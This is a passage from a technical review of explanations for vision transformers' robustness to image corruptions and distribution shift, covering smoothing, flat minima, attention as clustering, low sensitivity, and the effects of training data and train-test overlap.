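| Grouping | clutter, misleading backgrounds, local noise | new styles that change the object itself | any mixer that weights patches by similarity |
| Low sensitivity | small changes, especially to a few patches | large changes to the whole image | any mixer, if training makes the model insensitive |

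None of them predicts much benefit for paintings and sketches, where the whole image changes consistently.

### Why averaging removes noise

Suppose four neighbouring patches should all have the value 10, but noise has changed them to 12, 8, 12 and 8. Averaging each patch with its neighbour restores the 10s. If fog adds 3 to every patch instead, averaging leaves them all at 13. If the object really has stripes with the values 12, 8, 12 and 8, averaging erases them too. This kind of averaging is a low-pass filter, an operation that keeps gradual variation across an image and suppresses rapid variation.

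For independent random noise with standard deviation σ, a weighted average with weights $w_i$ has noise of

$$\sigma_{\text{out}}=\sigma\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Attention weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 reduce the noise to 0.72σ. Equal weights on three patches reduce it to 0.58σ, and equal weights on all 196 patches reduce it to 0.07σ. The formula assumes fixed weights, but in a ViT the noise also affects the queries and keys that determine them.

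Repeated averaging makes patches more alike. If two patches have the values 20 and 10, and each gives 0.7 of its weight to itself and 0.3 to the other, they become 17 and 13, then 15.8 and 14.2. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) defines a low-pass filter as an operation that, applied many times, makes the constant part of the signal dominate. A whole ViT need not behave this way, because its residual connections and feed-forward layers can preserve or restore the differences between patches.

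### Frequency tests

In *How Do Vision Transformers Work?*, Park and Kim (2022) trained a ResNet and several transformers for 300 epochs with DeiT-style augmentation. They then used a Fourier transform to split each layer's output into frequencies, with high frequencies representing rapid variation. Attention layers mostly reduced the high frequencies, though those in the early stages increased them, as did feed-forward layers. Attention layers also reduced the variance between positions, while convolutions increased it.

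They then added noise from one narrow frequency band at a time to the input images. High-frequency noise hurt the ResNet much more than the ViT, but the ViT was vulnerable to low-frequency noise. Smoothing predicts both results, because averaging reduces high frequencies and lets low ones through. It therefore doesn't explain robustness to fog well, since fog mainly changes brightness gradually across the image.

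The test compares whole models, so the ViT's resistance to high-frequency noise may not come from attention. The patchify stem combines 256 pixels in one linear step and could filter out fine noise before the first attention layer. Wang and colleagues found that such a stem made convolutional networks, which have no attention, more robust to corruptions.

Park and Kim also varied the attention itself. They trained ViTs on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with each position attending to a 3×3 window, a 5×5 window or the whole 8×8 grid. The 5×5 version had lower training and test error than the global one. Its test error was similar to the 3×3 version's, but it was significantly more robust to corruptions. Smoothing could explain this, since a 5×5 window averages over 25 positions rather than nine, but so could the larger receptive field.

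In the second, they replaced some of a ResNet-50's convolutions with attention within windows, mainly at the ends of its stages. The hybrid was more accurate than the convolutional networks on both clean and corrupted CIFAR-100 images. This is evidence that attention can improve a convolutional network, but some of the gain on corrupted images may come from the network being more accurate in general.

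The most direct test of smoothing adds a fixed 2×2 blur to convolutional networks. Park and Kim cite their own earlier finding that this improved both accuracy and robustness, so a network can benefit from smoothing without using attention.

### Flat minima and the choice of optimiser

Park and Kim also linked smoothing to the shape of the training loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely increase the loss, and sharp if they increase it quickly. Researchers often measure sharpness by the largest eigenvalue λ of the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Moving the weights a small distance δ from the minimum in the steepest direction raises the loss by about λδ²/2. The ViT had smaller eigenvalues than the ResNet, and Park and Kim concluded that attention flattens the loss and so improves accuracy and robustness when there is enough training data. With little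 data, the ViT also had many negative eigenvalues early in training, and they blamed these for its poor results on small datasets.

Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, found the opposite when they trained models on ImageNet with only basic augmentation. Their ViT ended in a much sharper minimum than the ResNet. They then retrained the models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

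$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho} L(w+\epsilon)$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights w a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss L fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. This roughly doubles the computation per update. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Model | Largest eigenvalue | Clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
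| ResNet-152 | 179.8 | 78.5 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-152 with SAM | 42.0 | 79.3 | 52.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | 738.8 | 74.6 | 46.6 |
| ViT-B/16 with SAM | 20.9 | 79.9 | 56.5 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 1644.4 | 66.4 | 33.8 |
| Mixer-B/16 with SAM | 22.5 | 77.4 | 48.8 |

The ResNet is 3.4 points more accurate than the ViT on corrupted images with ordinary optimisation, but the ViT is 4.3 points more accurate with SAM. The ViT's attention mechanism is the same in both cases, so a comparison with only one optimiser could have favoured either architecture, depending on which optimiser was used.

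Flatness still does not explain the ViT's robustness at a given clean accuracy. The gains that Chen and colleagues report imply that a ResNet-50 without SAM scored 76.0% on clean images and 44.6% on corrupted ones. The ordinary ViT scored lower on clean images (74.6%) but higher on corrupted ones (46.6%), even though it had converged to a sharp minimum. SAM made the Mixer almost as flat as the ViT but did not give it the same advantage. The Mixer scored 77.4% on clean images and 48.8% on corrupted ones, close to the 77.8% and 48.5% of a ResNet-101 without SAM.

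The two studies used different models and augmentation, and measured sharpness at different points in training. Augmentation alone probably doesn't explain their disagreement. In Chen and colleagues' tests, strong augmentation raised the ViT's largest eigenvalue to 1,659 but lowered the average loss after random changes to the weights from 6.66 to 1.23. A minimum can be flatter in most directions and sharper in the steepest one, so which minimum counts as sharper also depends on the measure.

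Chen and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 without the softmax, so its attention weights could be negative and no longer had to sum to one. The network fitted the training images better, but its clean accuracy fell from 74.6% to 70.5% and its largest eigenvalue rose to 1,236. Restricting attention to averages therefore seems to help a ViT generalise. They give no scores on shifted images for this model, so it is unclear whether it also lost robustness beyond the drop in clean accuracy.

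### Attention as clustering

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding The Robustness in Vision Transformers*, proposed that attention groups related patches and filters out irrelevant information. They derived a link between attention and clustering from the information bottleneck, a method of compressing data X into a code Z while keeping what is relevant to a target X′. It minimises

$$I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Z;X')$$

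where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable tells us about another, and β sets how much relevant information to keep. Here X is a noisy observation and X′ is the clean signal.

They started from an existing algorithm that uses this objective for clustering. The algorithm divides each data point among the clusters, giving more weight to nearby ones, and then recomputes each cluster's centre from the weighted points. They assumed very small Gaussian noise and Gaussian clusters that all have the same covariance Σ. The weight of point $x_i$ in a cluster with centre $\mu_c$ then depends on the squared distance

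$$(\mu_c-x_i)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_c-x_i)=\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+x_i^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i-2\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i$$

They also assumed that the first term on the right equals one for every centre. The second term is the same for every cluster, so it cancels when the weights are normalised. Apart from a factor for cluster size, this leaves

$$q(c\mid i)=\frac{\exp(2\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}{\sum_{c'}\exp(2\mu_{c'}^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}x_i)}$$

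This is a softmax of dot products, as in attention, and the new centre is a weighted sum of the data points.

However, each patch's weights sum to one over the clusters in the clustering step, whereas each output's weights sum to one over the patches in attention. Suppose two patches both give 0.9 of their weight to one cluster and 0.1 to another. The second cluster receives a total weight of only 0.2, but an attention output with equal scores for the two patches would give each a weight of 0.5. A cluster centre that matches no patch can therefore receive almost no weight, while an attention output is always a full average. The published formula also contains the logarithm of each cluster's share of the points, which is negative for any share below one, although a weight in an average should be positive.

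The derivation therefore shows only that, under strong assumptions, attention resembles one step of a clustering algorithm. Experiments are needed to test whether a trained ViT clusters patches into objects, whether successive blocks continue the same clustering, and whether clustering makes the model robust.

Zhou and colleagues looked for evidence of grouping by taking the dot product of every pair of patch vectors and counting the large eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. If two patches have the vector (1, 0) and two have (0, 1), the eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the count gives two groups. When they fed Gaussian noise into a small ViT, the number of large eigenvalues and the strength of the noise both fell across the middle blocks. In a ResNet-50, the noise fell mainly where the network reduced its resolution. But plain smoothing would produce the same pattern, because it makes patch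 vectors more alike and reduces noise. The measurement cannot show that the groups correspond to objects.

### Recipe, channel reweighting and attention

Zhou and colleagues also improved a ResNet-50 and a small ViT step by step, ending with the same DeiT training recipe for both. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Model | Clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.0 | 38.8 |
| with DeiT recipe | 79.0 | 43.9 |
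| and squeeze-and-excitation | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| and strided convolution for downsampling | 80.2 | 52.1 |
| ViT-S | 77.9 | 54.2 |
| with DeiT recipe | 79.3 | 57.1 |
| and 12 narrower blocks instead of 8 | 79.9 | 58.0 |

Squeeze-and-excitation averages each channel over the whole image and uses the averages to set each channel's weight. It uses global information but doesn't compare patches. Its apparent gain of 6.2 points on ImageNet-C needs confirmation, because the score before the module was added looks too low. Another table in the same paper lists 50.6% for a ResNet-50 with 79% clean accuracy, and Bai and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 49.7% with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe. If those scores are right, the module added little.

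The final ViT leads the final ResNet by 5.9 points on corrupted images at almost the same clean accuracy. Zhou and colleagues suggested that self-attention explains this gap, but the models still differ in other ways. Wang and colleagues' ResNet-DW gained about as much, 5.8 points, from the patchify stem alone.

To strengthen grouping, Zhou and colleagues designed the fully attentional network (FAN). It keeps attention between patches and adds attention between channels to the feed-forward part of each block. If Z has one row per channel and one column for each of n patches, the basic version computes

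$$\mathrm{CA}(Z)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(W'_QZ)(W'_KZ)^{\top}}{\sqrt{n}}\right)\mathrm{MLP}(Z)$$

where $W'_Q$ and $W'_K$ are learned matrices and MLP is the feed-forward network. The dot products compare channels across the image, so channels with similar spatial patterns reinforce each other. A more efficient version summarises all channels in one spatial map and reweights each channel according to its match with that map.

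| Model | Clean | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 79.9 | 58.1 |
| FAN with basic channel attention | 81.3 | 61.7 |
| FAN with squeeze-and-excitation instead | 81.2 | 62.0 |
| FAN with efficient channel attention | 82.5 | 64.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1 | 59.1 |

The efficient FAN beats ConvNeXt-T by 5.5 points on corrupted images, although its clean accuracy is only 0.4 points higher. It also leads by 4.9 points on ImageNet-A and 3.2 on ImageNet-R. A larger FAN beats ConvNeXt-B, which has similar clean accuracy, by only 0.5 points on ImageNet-A and 1.8 on ImageNet-R, so FAN's advantage is more consistent on corrupted images.

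FAN is a strong design, but it tests the grouping explanation only weakly, because the ViT already has attention between patches and FAN changes how the network combines channels. Squeeze-and-excitation, which computes no attention matrix, worked about as well as the basic channel attention. For comparisons with other published models, Zhou and colleagues also added depth-wise convolution to the feed-forward part, which could have contributed to the gains. In those comparisons, the small FAN beat DeiT-S by an average of 7.7 points on four kinds of blur and 6.4 on four kinds of noise. A noise-filtering explanation would not predict the larger gain on blur, which adds no noise to remove.

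Cluttered images would be a better test of the grouping explanation. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, Swin did much better than ConvNeXt on photographs with pasted objects, which fits that explanation. But in Pinto and colleagues' tests, misleading backgrounds affected ConvNeXt the least. VMamba, which doesn't compute similarities between pairs of patches, was about as robust to corruptions as DeiT-B, so that robustness doesn't require pairwise grouping. A causal test would disrupt the grouping in a trained ViT while preserving the amount of averaging, then compare how much accuracy it loses on clean and cluttered images.

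### Low sensitivity

The low-sensitivity explanation comes from research on Boolean functions, which take a string of bits and return one of two values. The sensitivity of a function f at an input x is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped one at a time:

$$S(f,x)=\sum_{i=1}^{d}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x)\neq f(x^{\oplus i})\big]$$

Here d is the number of bits, $x^{\oplus i}$ is x with bit i flipped, and the bracket is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 otherwise. With three bits, a function that returns the first bit always has a sensitivity of 1. Parity, which depends on whether the number of ones is odd, always has a sensitivity of 3. The majority function has a sensitivity of 0 when all three bits agree and 2 otherwise, for an average of 1.5. *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) describes sensitivity as a discrete analogue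 of smoothness and uses it to study which functions transformers tend to learn.

*Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions* (Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proves two results about Boolean inputs. The first concerns transformers with linear attention, which omits the softmax, in a theoretical limit where a fixed kernel (a measure of similarity between inputs) approximates the network. In this limit, simpler components of a function have kernel eigenvalues at least as large as those of more complex ones, so the network learns the simpler ones no more slowly. This ordering holds separately for components that involve an even number of bits and those that involve an odd number, so the preference for simplicity is weak. The proof relies on the kernel depending only on the inner product of two inputs. Fully connected networks also have such kernels, so the theorem does not explain why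 transformers should be less sensitive than other networks.

The second result applies to any Boolean function, whatever network computes it. Suppose each bit keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random one. If the function's highest sensitivity at any input is $S_{\max}$, then

$$\Pr[f(x)\neq f(x')]\le \tfrac12\left(1-\rho^{S_{\max}^2}\right)$$

where x′ is the noisy input. With ρ = 0.9, the bound is 5% for a maximum sensitivity of 1 and about 31% for a maximum of 3. A stable answer need not be correct, however. A function that always gives the same answer has zero sensitivity.

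For images, Vasudeva and colleagues added Gaussian noise to one patch at a time and measured how often the predicted class changed. They used training images and chose models with similar training accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the results were as follows.

| Model | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 36.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 8.3% |
| ConvMixer (patches and convolution) | 8.3% |
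| ViT-small | 0.5% |
| ViT-simple | 0.1% |

ConvMixer also starts by cutting the image into patches, so this step alone does not produce the ViTs' low sensitivity. The gap was much smaller between published ImageNet models, with a sensitivity of 1.9% for ViT-L/16 and 3.4% for ConvNeXt. It also shrank when the noise covered the whole image, as it does in ImageNet-C. Noise in one patch is more like the occlusion tests, where a ViT can rely on the undamaged patches.

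The ViTs were more accurate than the two convolutional networks on almost all corruptions of CIFAR-10, including weather effects. To test whether low sensitivity was responsible, Vasudeva and colleagues trained ViTs to be even less sensitive, either by adding noisy copies of the training images or by penalising changes in the output when a random patch became noisy. Both methods improved robustness, especially to noise and blur.

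This experiment intervenes on sensitivity but not on attention. Training with noise should improve robustness to noise, so the gain on blur is more informative. A useful test would be to train a convolutional network until it is no more sensitive than the ViT, then check whether the ViT is still more robust. In a related test on language models, replacing the softmax in attention with ReLU slightly lowered sensitivity, which suggests that low sensitivity does not require attention weights that sum to one.

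Low sensitivity may also be related to flat minima. According to *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), a transformer that fits a highly sensitive function must be in a very sharp minimum. When Vasudeva and colleagues penalised sensitivity in a ViT, random changes to its weights changed its output by 9.0 on average, down from 39.2. These results do not conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that an ordinary ViT can be both sharp and fairly robust, because a transformer that fits a function with low sensitivity can still be in a sharp minimum.

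*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) strengthens the theoretical case for a preference for low sensitivity, but also shows its limits. It proves that, for long enough inputs, a randomly initialised transformer almost surely computes a function with at least one input where flipping any one bit leaves the output unchanged. The theory predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn FIRST, the function that returns the first bit. In the paper's experiments, they learned it at practical input lengths, so a bias at initialisation does not determine what a trained model can do.

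*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) shows that the preference for low sensitivity can also do harm. It tested whether transformers trained on noisy bits learned the underlying noise-free function. The transformers succeeded on some parity and majority functions where LSTMs, an older kind of sequence model, failed. But they usually failed on random functions of a few bits, especially when the best predictor for the noisy data was less sensitive than the true function. In those cases, they learned to ignore input changes that alter the true function's output.

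## Separating the architecture from the training data

A ViT's robustness may come from its training data rather than its architecture. Data cannot explain the whole lead over convolutional networks, since Bai and colleagues found that DeiT-S beat ResNets when both were trained only on ImageNet. But most of the ViTs with high scores under distribution shift were trained on far more images than ImageNet contains, and often on more than the convolutional networks they were compared with.

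### Amount, diversity and overlap

Suppose a model has to recognise sketches of dogs. Its developers could increase the amount of training data by adding more photographs like those already in the training set. They could increase the diversity of the data by adding cartoons, paintings and sketches of other animals. Or they could increase its overlap with the test set by adding sketches of dogs, perhaps even the test images themselves. Each change may raise the score, but with enough overlap the test no longer measures how well the model recognises unfamiliar images.

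The amount of data seems to matter least for effective robustness. When Miller and colleagues changed the number of training images but kept the same kind of images, their models only moved along the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. But a large web collection is usually also more diverse than a small one, and more likely to contain pictures like those in the test sets.

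These effects are hard to separate from architecture in published models. *DINOv3* (2025), a report on image models trained without labels, compares twelve of the strongest image encoders (networks that turn an image into a vector), and all twelve are ViTs. Three of them were trained on datasets of three to four billion labelled images. Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) write in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* that many papers compare ViTs with the original ResNet, and that the strongest ViTs were pretrained with far more computation than earlier convolutional networks.

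### What made CLIP robust

CLIP, OpenAI's method of training on images and their captions, produced unusually robust models in 2021. They can classify images without training on ImageNet through zero-shot classification, which compares an image with a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and chooses the best match. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, but OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6.

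The most accurate CLIP models are ViTs, but OpenAI also trained ResNets in the same way and found that neither architecture nor model size affected robustness, according to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*. They tried to find which of the remaining differences between CLIP and other models explained its robustness.

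To test the effect of language supervision on robustness, Fang et al. (2022) recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet training photographs. They then trained ResNet-50 models on these images, some with captions as in CLIP and others with ordinary class labels. Both kinds of model showed roughly the same relationship between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy under distribution shift, and neither came close to the robustness of OpenAI's models. Starting from OpenAI's trained text encoder raised accuracy but not effective robustness, which is accuracy under shift beyond what ImageNet accuracy predicts.

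They next took YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million Flickr images on which CLIP does gain robustness, and removed most of the language. They first trained a ViT-B/16 on the images alone, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions named exactly one ImageNet class, using that class as the label. This model scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model with the same architecture. The two models also had similar effective robustness. Captions are therefore unnecessary for this gain, though they make it easier to assemble a varied dataset.

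Fang and colleagues also ruled out CLIP's contrastive loss and the wording of the captions used for classification as explanations for its robustness. They concluded that the training distribution was almost entirely responsible. Their evidence is strong on the role of language but weaker on which property of the distribution matters, since YFCC-15M may be more varied than ImageNet and may also contain more pictures like the test images. The ImageNet caption experiments also used a ResNet, while the YFCC comparison used ViTs, so excluding architecture as the cause depends largely on OpenAI's earlier result.

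### Different architectures on the same data

Smith and colleagues tested whether convolutional networks fall behind vision transformers (ViTs) when both are trained on billions of images. They pretrained NFNets, convolutional networks without normalisation layers, on JFT-4B, a dataset of about 4 billion labelled images. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, they compared the best NFNet with published ViTs pretrained on the similar JFT-3B. The compute figures are their estimates, in thousands of core hours on the same type of chip.

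| Model | Type | Pretraining compute | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

At similar compute, the convolutional network was as accurate as the transformers. NFNets also benefited greatly from the extra images, since the best published accuracy for an NFNet trained without them was 86.8%. Smith and colleagues tested only clean images, so they did not measure accuracy under distribution shift. But clean accuracy predicts accuracy on many shifted sets, so their result makes a large advantage for ViTs on those sets less likely.

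OpenAI trained its CLIP ResNets and ViTs on the same image–caption pairs, so comparing them under shift tests the architecture directly. *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* (2022) found that both families gained more from scale on zero-shot classification, and less on retrieval, than models trained on LAION, so the dataset seems to have determined the scaling pattern. However, Dünkel and colleagues found a difference between the families on their generated images.

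| OpenAI CLIP model | No shift | Strongest shift | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 81% | 67% | 14 |
| ResNet-101 | 86% | 74% | 12 |
| ViT-B/32 | 87% | 77% | 10 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 81% | 6 |
| ViT-L/14 | 87% | 82% | 5 |

ResNet-101 and ViT-B/32 have almost the same accuracy without shift, and under shift the ViT loses only two points less. Reducing the ViT's patches from 32 to 16 pixels reduces the loss by another four points, although both versions use the same kind of attention. The smaller patches also give the model four times as many tokens to process, so the extra computation may explain the improvement. *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models* found that smaller patches improved robustness in some domains but not in others.

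In *Scaling (Down) CLIP*, Li, Xie and Cubuk (2024) compared more architectures, training ResNet-50, ConvNeXt-T, ViT-B/32, Swin-T and an MLP-Mixer on image–caption pairs from one web collection. They chose versions that need similar computation per image. At comparable ImageNet accuracy, the two transformers did better on the shifted sets, especially ImageNet-A. This is among the best evidence that transformers keep some advantage when the training data are the same, but ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet misclassified, which may explain part of the advantage.

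The ranking changed when Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each frozen encoder. ViT-B/32 and the Mixer were then the more robust models at similar clean accuracy. The Mixer has no attention, so this result points to some other property that the two share. Li and colleagues suggested that both models make weaker assumptions about images and are therefore less likely to overfit the training dataset.

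They also found that ViT-B/32 was the most accurate of the five encoders in zero-shot tests when all were trained for the same number of steps. *ViTamin* (2024), which used another web dataset, DataComp-1B, found instead that ConvNeXt beat ViTs with 32-pixel patches at every size and lost only to those with smaller patches. The results may differ because of how the models were matched. Equal computation gives ViT-B/32 about three times as many parameters as ConvNeXt-T, an advantage it would not have if the models were matched by parameter count.

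State-space models have also done well on equal data. *CLIMP* (2026) compared image encoders based on Mamba, a state-space architecture, with ViTs in CLIP training on CC12M, which has about 12 million image-text pairs. The best Mamba encoder averaged 35.2% over five ImageNet variants, two points above the best transformer. The paper also claims to beat a ViT-B/16 that scored 42.3% after training on a dataset 167 times larger, and concludes that architecture can outweigh the amount of data. That score is higher than the best Mamba average, so the claim cannot be about the average over all five variants, and it is weak support for such a general conclusion.

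### ViT and ConvNeXt students of one teacher

*DINOv3* offers a comparison on a much larger scale. Its main model is a ViT with about 7 billion parameters, trained without labels. *Rethinking Feature Conditioning for Robust Forged Media Detection* (2026) reports that the training set contained about 1.7 billion images. The developers then used the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher for smaller ViTs and ConvNeXts.

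The table shows the students' results on 512×512-pixel images. Clean accuracy is accuracy on ImageNet-ReaL, which consists of ImageNet's validation photographs with improved labels. ObjectNet contains photographs of everyday objects with unusual backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Compute is in billions of operations per image.

| Student | Parameters (millions) | Compute | Clean | ImageNet-R | ObjectNet |
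|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 | 63 | 87.0 | 60.4 | 50.9 |
| ViT-S+ | 29 | 79 | 88.0 | 68.8 | 54.6 |
| ViT-B | 86 | 216 | 89.3 | 76.7 | 64.1 |
| ViT-L | 300 | 721 | 90.2 | 88.1 | 74.8 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 | 1,903 | 90.3 | 90.0 | 78.6 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 29 | 20 | 87.7 | 74.1 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 50 | 46 | 88.7 | 74.1 | 58.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 89 | 81 | 89.2 | 78.2 | 61.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 198 | 152 | 89.4 | 82.4 | 65.2 |

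The base-sized students are the most closely matched pair, with nearly equal size and clean accuracy. ConvNeXt-B leads by 1.5 points on ImageNet-R and ViT-B by 2.8 on ObjectNet, so neither is more robust in general. ConvNeXt-B needs less than half the computation. ConvNeXt-T's scores on the shifted sets are identical to those of ConvNeXt-S, which may be a misprint, so its apparent large lead over the equally large ViT-S+ is uncertain.

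How the large models compare depends on whether they are matched by clean accuracy or by parameter count. ConvNeXt-L's clean accuracy is just above ViT-B's. Interpolating between ViT-B and ViT-L suggests that a ViT with the same clean accuracy as ConvNeXt-L would score about 78.0% on ImageNet-R and 65.3% on ObjectNet. ConvNeXt-L does better than that on ImageNet-R and about the same on ObjectNet. A ViT with as many parameters as ConvNeXt-L would probably beat it on both, because the ViTs improve rapidly between 86 and 300 million parameters.

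These results show that a network without attention can acquire such robust features, but not that a ConvNeXt could have learned them on its own, since the teacher is itself a transformer. In Bai and colleagues' distillation experiment, a ResNet gained little robustness from DeiT-S, but both had trained only on ImageNet. A more varied collection of images would let the student learn how the teacher responds to drawings and other unusual pictures, which may be why distillation worked better for the ConvNeXts.

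### The same architecture with different training

*DINOv3* also compares its distilled ConvNeXts with the original ones, which learned from labels on ImageNet-22k, essentially the same collection as ImageNet-21k. The original ConvNeXt-B has 89.3% clean accuracy on 256-pixel images and scores 57.3% on ImageNet-R and 53.6% on ObjectNet. The distilled version has slightly lower clean accuracy, 88.5%, but scores 77.2% on ImageNet-R and 56.2% on ObjectNet. The gain of almost 20 points on ImageNet-R is far larger than the difference between ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B with the same teacher. But both the data and the training method changed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data.

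In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022) varied the pretraining data within both families. A spurious correlation is a pattern that holds for most training images but has nothing to do with the correct answer. Their main dataset, Waterbirds, consists of birds pasted onto photographs of water or land. Most waterbirds in its 4,795 training images appear over water, and only 56 appear over land. A model that relies on the background will misclassify those exceptions, so the usual score is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any combination of bird and background.

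The models were pretrained on either ImageNet or ImageNet-21k and then fine-tuned on Waterbirds. ViT and DeiT models of the same size have the same architecture, so the table lists them together.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Worst group, ImageNet | Worst group, ImageNet-21k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti / ViT-Ti | 5.6 | 41.8% | 71.7% | 29.9 |
| DeiT-S / ViT-S | 21.8 | 46.7% | 85.5% | 38.8 |
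| DeiT-B / ViT-B | 86.1 | 44.6% | 89.3% | 44.7 |
| BiT-50x1 | 23.5 | 63.5% | 75.1% | 11.6 |
| BiT-101x1 | 42.5 | 64.9% | 77.5% | 12.6 |
| BiT-50x3 | 211 | 60.3% | 80.5% | 20.2 |

Every convolutional network beat every transformer by at least 13 points in worst-group accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet, but the small and base ViTs beat every BiT model after pretraining on ImageNet-21k. Overall accuracy doesn't fully explain the reversal. With ImageNet pretraining, DeiT-B and BiT-50x1 averaged 85.9% and 86.3% over the whole test set, yet their worst-group accuracies differed by 19 points.

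The best ViT's lead seems to come only partly from ignoring the background. In a companion test, Ghosal and colleagues placed the same bird over both water and land, then measured how often a model that was right on one picture gave the same answer for the other. ViT-B did so for 93.9% of the pairs and BiT-50x3 for 92.9%. That 1-point gap is much smaller than their 8.8-point gap in worst-group accuracy.

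CelebA is a set of celebrity portraits in which most of the people with grey hair are men. After pretraining on ImageNet-21k, ViT-B had a worst-group accuracy of 94.1% on CelebA, compared with 89.8% for BiT-50x3. When the researchers removed 90% of the Waterbirds training images that showed waterbirds over land, which are exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background, BiT-50x1's worst-group accuracy fell almost to chance, while ViT-S's declined less.

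They credited global attention as well as data. When they limited how far patches in a fine-tuned ViT-B could attend, worst-group accuracy fell steadily as they tightened the limit. At the shortest distance, the model misclassified every image in the smallest group. But the model had trained with unrestricted attention, so the restriction disrupted computations it had learned to rely on. A ViT trained with local attention from the start might have learned to manage without the distant patches.

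In *Are Vision Transformers Always More Robust Than Convolutional Neural Networks?*, Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2021) had already questioned explanations based on architecture alone. They found that convolutional networks were competitive with transformers in some important cases when pretraining and fine-tuning were similar. They recommended studying how architecture, pretraining and fine-tuning interact instead of looking for intrinsic properties of transformers.

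### Training images that resemble the test images

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, measured how far overlap between training and test images explains CLIP's scores. They found that LAION-400M, a web collection of about 400 million image-text pairs, contains near duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, while ImageNet's training set contains near duplicates of only 0.04%. A CLIP model trained on LAION correctly classified 35% of sketches with no close counterpart in the training data and up to 69% of those with a near duplicate. This correlation alone doesn't show that the counterparts helped, because sketches in a common style may be both more likely to have counterparts and easier to recognise.

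They therefore removed the similar images and trained the model again. To measure similarity, they used an existing CLIP model to turn each image into a vector and took the cosine of the angle between two vectors. For each test image $t_i$, they found the closest image in ImageNet's training set:

$$s_i=\max_{x\in\text{ImageNet}} s(t_i,x)$$

They then deleted every LAION image $x$ with $s(t_i,x)>s_i$ for any test image $t_i$. Suppose the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a dog has a similarity of 0.6, and three LAION images have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5. The procedure deletes the first two and keeps the third. Afterwards, no LAION image is closer to a test image than the closest ImageNet training photograph is.

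To save computation, they started from a 200-million-image version of LAION with redundant images removed, and added ImageNet's training set. They trained a ViT-B/32 from scratch on each reduced dataset. The figures are zero-shot accuracies in per cent.

| Similar images removed for | Images removed (millions) | Clean | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no test set | 0 | 68.7 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 23.3 |
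| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 | 68.3 | 44.8 | 69.4 | 22.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 5.7 | 68.7 | 46.9 | 69.5 | 23.4 |
| all six test sets | 12.4 | 68.1 | 44.1 | 67.9 | 22.2 |

Removing training images similar to ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that set by 5.4 points, and removing those similar to ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.4 points. The smaller dataset is unlikely to be the cause, because halving LAION by removing redundant images had lowered accuracy by less than one point on either set. Removing similar images made little difference on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2 and ObjectNet.

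CLIP kept most of its robustness. An ImageNet-trained model with the same clean accuracy should score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, while CLIP still scored 44.8%. Relative to that baseline, highly similar images explain about 15% of CLIP's original effective robustness. Still, a loss of three to five points is about as large as many reported differences between ViTs and convolutional networks. Overlap between training and test images could therefore determine which model appears more robust when only one was trained on web data.

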